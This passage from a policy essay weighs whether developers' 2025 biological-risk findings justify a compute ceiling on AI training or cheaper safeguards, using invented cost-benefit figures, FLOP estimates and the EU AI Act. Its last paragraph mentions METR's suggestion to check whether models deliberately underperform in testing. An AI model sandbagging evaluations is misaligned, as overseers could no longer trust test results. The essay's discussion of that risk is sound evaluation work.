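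Someone whose case rests on biology cannot give that reply, at least on MIRI's account, since Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive the misuse of AI for weapons. A ceiling might also increase some biological dangers. Bengio and colleagues consider AI that improves pathogen detection, vaccines and drugs a key defence, especially because safeguards are limited. The MIRI draft would allow narrow AI for particular uses, which would preserve some of this defensive work, but nobody knows how much of it depends on large general-purpose models.

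### Why safeguards need less evidence than a ceiling

A precautionary finding can be enough to justify a minor measure but not nearly enough to justify a drastic one. Similarly, a homeowner who smells something odd will open a window without knowing whether there is a gas leak, but would want to be much surer before demolishing the kitchen.

A simple rule makes the comparison exact. A measure is worth taking when:

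*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

A measure is worth its cost if *p* × *s* × *L* is at least *C*, where *p* is the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *L* is the expected loss if it has, *s* is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and *C* is the measure's cost. The lowest probability at which the measure is worth its cost is therefore *C*/(*s* × *L*). Because *L* is an average that includes cases where nobody attacks, it may be much smaller than the damage from a successful attack.

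Suppose the loss *L* is 1,000 units. Safeguards cost 1 unit and prevent half the loss, while a ceiling costs 200 and prevents 80%. All the numbers in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works.

- Safeguards are worth their cost above 1/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2%.
- A ceiling in a world without safeguards is worth its cost above 200/(0.8 × 1,000), or 25%.
- If safeguards are already in place, the ceiling raises the share prevented only from 50% to 80%. It is then worth its cost above 200/(0.3 × 1,000), or about 67%.

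A developer that puts the chance of a crossing at one in fifty should therefore adopt the safeguards, which would save an expected 10 units at a cost of 1. This makes Anthropic's rule sensible even if most of the models it applies to are harmless. At 37%, the figure the listener in the earlier example reached after hearing a declaration, the safeguards are clearly justified. A ceiling would be justified too if there were no safeguards. But the companies announced their safeguards together with the findings, so the ceiling has to be judged by what it would add to them, and 37% is well short of the 67% needed to justify that addition.

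The 67% figure is based on the assumption that the ceiling would prevent all the harm that safeguards prevent, and some more. If the ceiling instead stopped 80% of the harm that safeguards let through, it would prevent another 40% of the original loss, and the figure would fall to 50%. At 37%, the ceiling would still not be worth its cost.

Other changes would reverse the result. Each row of the table changes one number and assumes that safeguards are in place:

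| Change | Ceiling worth its cost above | Worth it at 37%? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | No |
| Average loss of 3,000 units, not 1,000 | 22% | Yes |
| Ceiling costs 50 units, not 200 | 17% | Yes |
| Safeguards prevent 10% of the loss, not 50% | 29% | Yes |
| Ceiling also averts other dangers worth 100 units | 33% | Yes |
| Ceiling prevents 60% of the loss, not 80% | Never | No |

In the last row, the ceiling would add only 10 percentage points to what safeguards achieve. Even if a crossing is certain, that is worth at most 100 units, which is less than the ceiling costs.

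Someone who believes that a typical crossing would be three times as harmful, or that safeguards barely work, can therefore reasonably support a ceiling on the same evidence about the model. They would disagree with a sceptic about the loss or the safeguards, and a better biology test would not settle that disagreement. The findings may change the decision of someone who already thinks other dangers justify most of the ceiling's cost. At 37%, the ceiling's extra protection against biological harm is worth 111 units, so the other dangers would have to account for the remaining 89. The findings make no difference to the decision for those who, like Scher and colleagues, think the other dangers justify the whole cost.

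Cheaper measures also deserve comparison with a ceiling. Suppose governments required every developer to use safeguards and every DNA supplier to screen orders, at a cost of 10 units, and that this raised the share prevented from 50% to 70%. The requirement would be worth its cost above 10/(0.2 × 1,000), or 5%. A ceiling would then add only another 10 percentage points, so its biological benefits alone could never cover its cost of 200 units. A ceiling therefore looks much better if governments consider it before these other measures than if they consider it after them.

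An important weakness of the rule is that it treats the decision as one a government makes once, on today's evidence, although the government could wait and learn more. The larger laboratory trial described earlier would move the listener from 37% to about 90% or 11%, clearly above or below 67%. That is a good reason to run the trial before committing to a ceiling, unless much of the harm is likely to happen during the trial.

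### The precautionary principle

Many people would object to this whole calculation because they think governments should act first and measure later when a danger is grave enough. This idea, the precautionary principle, has a respectable history in international law, although its main texts set out a weaker version than its reputation suggests.

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. It says that governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. If a similar rule applied to AI, a government could not dismiss the 2025 findings merely because nobody had proved that a model crossed the threshold. But the measures would still have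 to be cost-effective, and the rule would not show that a ceiling is better than safeguards.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health has a more detailed rule. Article 5.7 allows a country to adopt a provisional measure based on the relevant information available when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The country must then seek the information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk, and review the measure within a reasonable period. For example, a country could restrict imports of a food it suspects of carrying a disease, but it could not keep the restriction indefinitely without investigating.

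Neither text covers AI models, but Article 5.7 is a useful standard for judging precautions. Anthropic's protections for Opus 4 met half of it, since the company called them provisional but appears never to have determined whether they were necessary. Google DeepMind came closer to meeting the standard because it reached a conclusion about Deep Think within about three months, although it did not explain how.

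A ceiling based on the biological findings would need an expiry date, a programme of trials, and a statement of which results would end it. The MIRI draft, by contrast, could last for decades, and the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it are mostly about alignment, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems. A trial that found no biological danger in any current model would do little to meet those conditions. This is consistent with Scher and colleagues' reasons for wanting the treaty, but it makes the draft a poor fit for a government whose only grounds are the biological findings.

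A ceiling would also make some of the necessary evidence harder to get. Researchers could keep testing existing models but could not find out how dangerous a larger one would be, because nobody would be allowed to train it. Safeguards do not have this drawback, since developers can still test a model with its safeguards turned off.

The case for acting early is nevertheless strong when harm is irreversible and proof would come too late. An attack that killed many people would settle whether novices can use a model to make a weapon, but nobody should wait for that. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of nuclear weapons, since people can reliably predict that one would do extensive harm without seeing it explode. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that AI chips will be harder to find the more they spread. On this view, an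 unnecessary ceiling is a smaller mistake than allowing a pandemic, because the ceiling can be lifted.

That contrast is real but overstated, because a ceiling can also have irreversible effects. If it delays a treatment, repealing it later won't undo the harm to patients who went without. The agencies and powers that enforce a treaty may also remain after the reason for it is gone.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance because regulation creates risks as well as reducing them. If a possible catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, the ban itself may be forbidden on the same grounds. A compute ceiling might prevent a biological attack, but it might also delay a vaccine that would have stopped one. Under the MIRI draft, countries could also go beyond sanctions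 to disrupt a rival's AI project, which carries some risk of conflict. Applying the principle only to the dangers of AI would count the prevented attack but ignore the delayed vaccine and the risk of conflict.

Sunstein still accepts a narrower precautionary principle for potentially catastrophic risks, even when nobody can assign them reliable probabilities, as long as governments consider what their precautions cost. The biological risks at issue arguably fit that description. But a government following this principle would have to compare a ceiling with cheaper ways of reducing the same danger, and would turn first to international rules on safeguards and DNA screening.

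## Whether the findings can set the level of a ceiling

A government that decided on a ceiling anyway would need a number in FLOP. The developers' findings concern named models, so someone would have to work out each one's training compute, then choose a number that separates the models developers cleared from those they could not.

### Deriving a number

Suppose a developer tests four models under the same rule, with these invented results:

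| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10²⁵ | Cleared |
| B | 4 × 10²⁵ | Cleared |
| C | 16 × 10²⁵ | Not cleared |
| D | 50 × 10²⁵ | Not cleared |

B is the largest model the developer cleared, and C is the smallest it could not clear. A ceiling that permits A and B but prevents C and D must therefore be at least 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and less than 16 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cautious government would choose the bottom of that range, and a lenient one would choose a figure just under the top. A natural compromise is the geometric mean, 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice B's compute and half of C's.

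The upper bound is the level of compute at which the developer starts to doubt that a model is safe, which may be well below the level at which models become dangerous. The range can also shift without any change to the models. If test questions leak and the developer can no longer clear B, the range falls to between 1 and 4 × 10²⁵. If the developer reassesses C and clears it, as Google DeepMind eventually did with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the range rises to between 16 and 50 × 10²⁵.

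### The missing figures

Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish the training compute of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's list of models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP includes estimates of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Opus 4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Claude Sonnet 4, both of which Epoch calls speculative. Anthropic assessed these two models under the same policy and cleared only Sonnet 4, so they are the closest real match to the invented example. A ceiling based on them would fall between 5 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But Epoch thinks Opus 4 may have taken as little as 5 × 10²⁵, the same as its estimate for Sonnet 4, which would leave no range in which to set the ceiling.

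For several other models, Epoch estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because Epoch assumed that it does in order to make them. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes are under 10²⁵ FLOP, but it cannot confidently rule out that they exceed it. A regulator who relied on outside estimates would have the same kind of doubt about compute that developers had about biological risk.

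The largest training run with a figure in the list is xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It provides neither bound, because xAI had published no biological tests by June 2025 and so had neither cleared the model nor found that it could not.

Even rough estimates are useful for judging the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Sonnet 4 probably took about 50 times that much compute, and Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the biological risk threshold. The biological findings therefore don't support so low a limit, though there may be other good reasons for it.

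### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Deriving a ceiling in this way assumes that models trained with more compute are more capable in biology. OpenAI's 2025 releases fit that assumption badly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5, released in February, very likely took more compute than GPT-5, released in August. Yet of the two, OpenAI treated only GPT-5 as High. OpenAI's report on GPT-4.5 (2025) describes it as the company's largest model yet and rates it Medium for CBRN risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

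The two labels come from different versions of OpenAI's framework. In February, OpenAI could release GPT-4.5 only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, according to the web page for OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*. Under the version it adopted in April, OpenAI can release a High model once it has sufficiently reduced the risks, so the High label only committed it to stronger safeguards for GPT-5. This made it easier for OpenAI to apply the label as a precaution in August, which could partly explain the change of label.

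The scores suggest that GPT-4.5 would not have been rated High under the new framework either. OpenAI reports that it did worse on most of the framework's tests than the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini and the web-browsing tool deep research. On the open-ended protocol questions, GPT-4.5 scored 18%, against 24% for o1 and 28% for deep research. It matched deep research on tacit knowledge, at 72%, and the reasoning models on virology. On a test of sensitive information about five stages of making a biological threat, GPT-4.5 scored 0% on one stage even before safety training, while OpenAI reports that the helpful-only GPT-5 seemed able to bring together information on all five. OpenAI also did not treat o3, which was stronger than o1, as High in April.

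The comparison with o3-mini is an even bigger problem for a compute ceiling. o3-mini did better than GPT-4.5 on most of OpenAI's tests. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini was probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5. If both estimates are right, o3-mini used less than a sixth of the compute.

When the order reverses like this, no ceiling can permit every cleared model and ban every model OpenAI could not clear. Suppose GPT-5 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an invented figure, and GPT-4.5 counts as cleared. GPT-4.5, the largest cleared run at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then used more compute than GPT-5, the smallest run that produced a model OpenAI could not clear. A ceiling above both figures would permit both models, one below both would ban both, and one between them would ban GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and permit GPT-5.

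Even an accurate figure for GPT-5's compute would be a doubtful basis for a ceiling, because OpenAI classified the model as High mainly to prepare for later models. A ceiling set just below that figure would partly reflect OpenAI's release plans.

Epoch AI explains the reversal by a change in training methods. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge dataset, then refine it in post-training. Until recently, pre-training usually took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason, which made post-training far more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, so a ceiling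 would have to fall to about a ninth of its level to exclude an equally capable model. Epoch stresses that the saving is a rough estimate and differs between benchmarks.

If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Negotiators in 2024 would therefore have had reason to think a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would prevent it. If Epoch is right about both models, that ceiling would not have affected GPT-5.

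The reversal may be temporary. Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, once the company had learned to apply the new methods to larger models. Successive flagships would then use increasing amounts of compute again, but small models could still benefit from the same methods.

### Capability added after training

ChatGPT agent raises a different problem, because its advantage over o3 came largely from browsing and other tools. OpenAI describes the two as belonging to the same family. It trained the agent further but has not published how much compute that took. If the extra training used little compute compared with o3's training, any ceiling that permitted o3 would in practice have permitted the agent too.

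Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it do more computation for each answer. OpenAI ran its biological tests on GPT-5 in a mode that does this extra computation in parallel, because it can raise scores on some tests. A limit on training compute doesn't cover this computation or the tools, so a government that measured only training could miss part of the capability that worried OpenAI.

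### What compute does predict

Defenders of a ceiling can fairly reply that these are close comparisons, and that compute predicts capability much better across larger gaps. The best recent evidence is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance.

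They also found large differences in efficiency between models from the same developer. After allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. This makes it possible to estimate how often the model with more compute would also be the more capable one. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the gap between those percentiles covers 2.56 standard deviations. One standard deviation is then log₁₀(41)/2.56, or 0.63, and the standard deviation of the difference between two models is √2 times that, or 0.89. If one model has *k* times as much compute as the other, the chance that it is the more capable is:

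P = Φ(log₁₀ *k* / 0.89)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. On a mathematics test, where the efficiency gap was 186-fold, the 0.89 becomes 1.25.

| Compute advantage | Chance of being more capable, MMLU-Pro | Same, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 63% | 59% |
| 3 times | 70% | 65% |
| 10 times | 87% | 79% |
| 100 times | 99% | 94% |

These percentages are only a guide, because they apply to models from the same developer and period, and frontier models may vary less than the full sample. But they support both sides, because a model with a hundred times the compute of another is nearly always more capable, while a model with twice the compute is more capable only slightly more often than chance. On Epoch's estimates, Opus 4 had three times as much compute as Sonnet 4. A ceiling meant to separate models this close in compute would rely on compute in the range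 where it predicts capability least well.

Frontier models are often that close in compute. In a footnote to its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI writes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including o3, took less than three times GPT-4's compute. Models became far more capable in that time, and compute can't account for most of the improvement. The 80–90% that Mertens and colleagues report need not conflict with this, because they compared models over a much wider range, in which the compute of the best-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold.

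Nobody appears to have done a similar analysis for practical biology. The mathematics result suggests that compute may be a worse guide to specific skills, perhaps because some developers train for them. GPT-4.5, for example, had the best MMLU-Pro score in the newest part of the sample but did worse than o1 at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Efficiency also improves over time. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a given score took 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024, counting only improvements that developers across the field shared. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP set in early 2023 would therefore have permitted, by late 2024, a model that would have taken 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the ceiling was set. Among major developers, the smallest run that reached one low fixed score shrank 50-fold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly concludes,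 based on open models that run on a personal computer, that new frontier capabilities will probably be widely available in less than a year.

### Measuring compute and measuring capability

The defenders also reply that compute is easier to measure, and their argument is the stronger one on this point. An inspector can calculate a training run's compute with the usual formula, which is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion pieces of text takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The inspector can also multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed, the same training run takes about 104 days, so a developer that claimed to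 have finished it in 30 days would have to explain the difference.

These calculations need honest records, or monitoring that makes dishonest ones hard to keep. They also need a definition of which compute counts toward a model's total. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute for a larger model that generated some of its training data. If it doesn't, a developer could use a model that predates the treaty to help train better ones under the limit. But governments could settle such questions in the treaty, and they can estimate compute before a run starts.

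They have no comparable formula for biological capability. Chan and colleagues point out that models can solve some tests on genetic sequences using simple clues such as a sequence's length, so the same test may be meaningful for one model and trivial for another. They also describe a study in which a model's tendency to refuse requests poorly predicted how risky the proteins it designed were.

It may be easier to agree on what to test for than on the test itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of company policies, finds considerable overlap between Anthropic's lower biological threshold and OpenAI's High threshold, but also that Anthropic's current policy no longer specifies beforehand which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. A company may reasonably want that flexibility, but a treaty could hardly allow it, because governments would have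 no way to check whether a rival had followed the rule.

### A fixed number, a reviewed number or a filter

The findings cannot support a fixed ceiling because the compute figures are missing, the one usable pair of estimates may overlap, and any fixed limit would allow more capable models each year.

Governments could instead review the ceiling regularly and lower it as training became more efficient. They could raise it in response to larger models passing their tests only if the treaty permitted some supervised experimental runs above the ceiling. Otherwise there would be no larger models to test, and the reviews could only lower the ceiling.

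The evidence best supports a capability test with compute as a first filter. Any developer planning a training run above a certain size would have to notify a regulator and have the model tested, and the results would determine what safeguards the model needs. Compute is accurate enough for this purpose because if the filter catches a harmless model, the developer only pays for unnecessary tests, whereas a ceiling at the same level would ban the model.

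The European Union's AI Act already works roughly like this. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above the threshold by about mid-2025. A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would have prohibited all of them, including Sonnet 4, whereas the Act requires their developers to look for the kind of danger that worried Anthropic and OpenAI.

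A filter at 10²⁵ FLOP would still miss some models that deserve testing. Epoch AI thinks o4-mini is probably below it, yet o4-mini came closer than any of the other 17 models Shanghai AI Lab tested to the laboratory's warning line for troubleshooting. Lowering the filter would catch more such models, but it would add to a testing workload that is already growing. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. It would be better to keep the filter and add other triggers, such as a high score on a quick standard test or new tools that let an existing model do much more. A trigger for new tools would have caught ChatGPT agent whatever its training compute was.

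A treaty would also have to specify what happens when testers can neither confirm nor rule out that a model is dangerous. If the penalty were a ban, developers would have a strong reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities, so outsiders would need to do much of the testing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5. It warned in OpenAI's report that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a finished model, and suggested testing models during development and checking whether they deliberately underperform.
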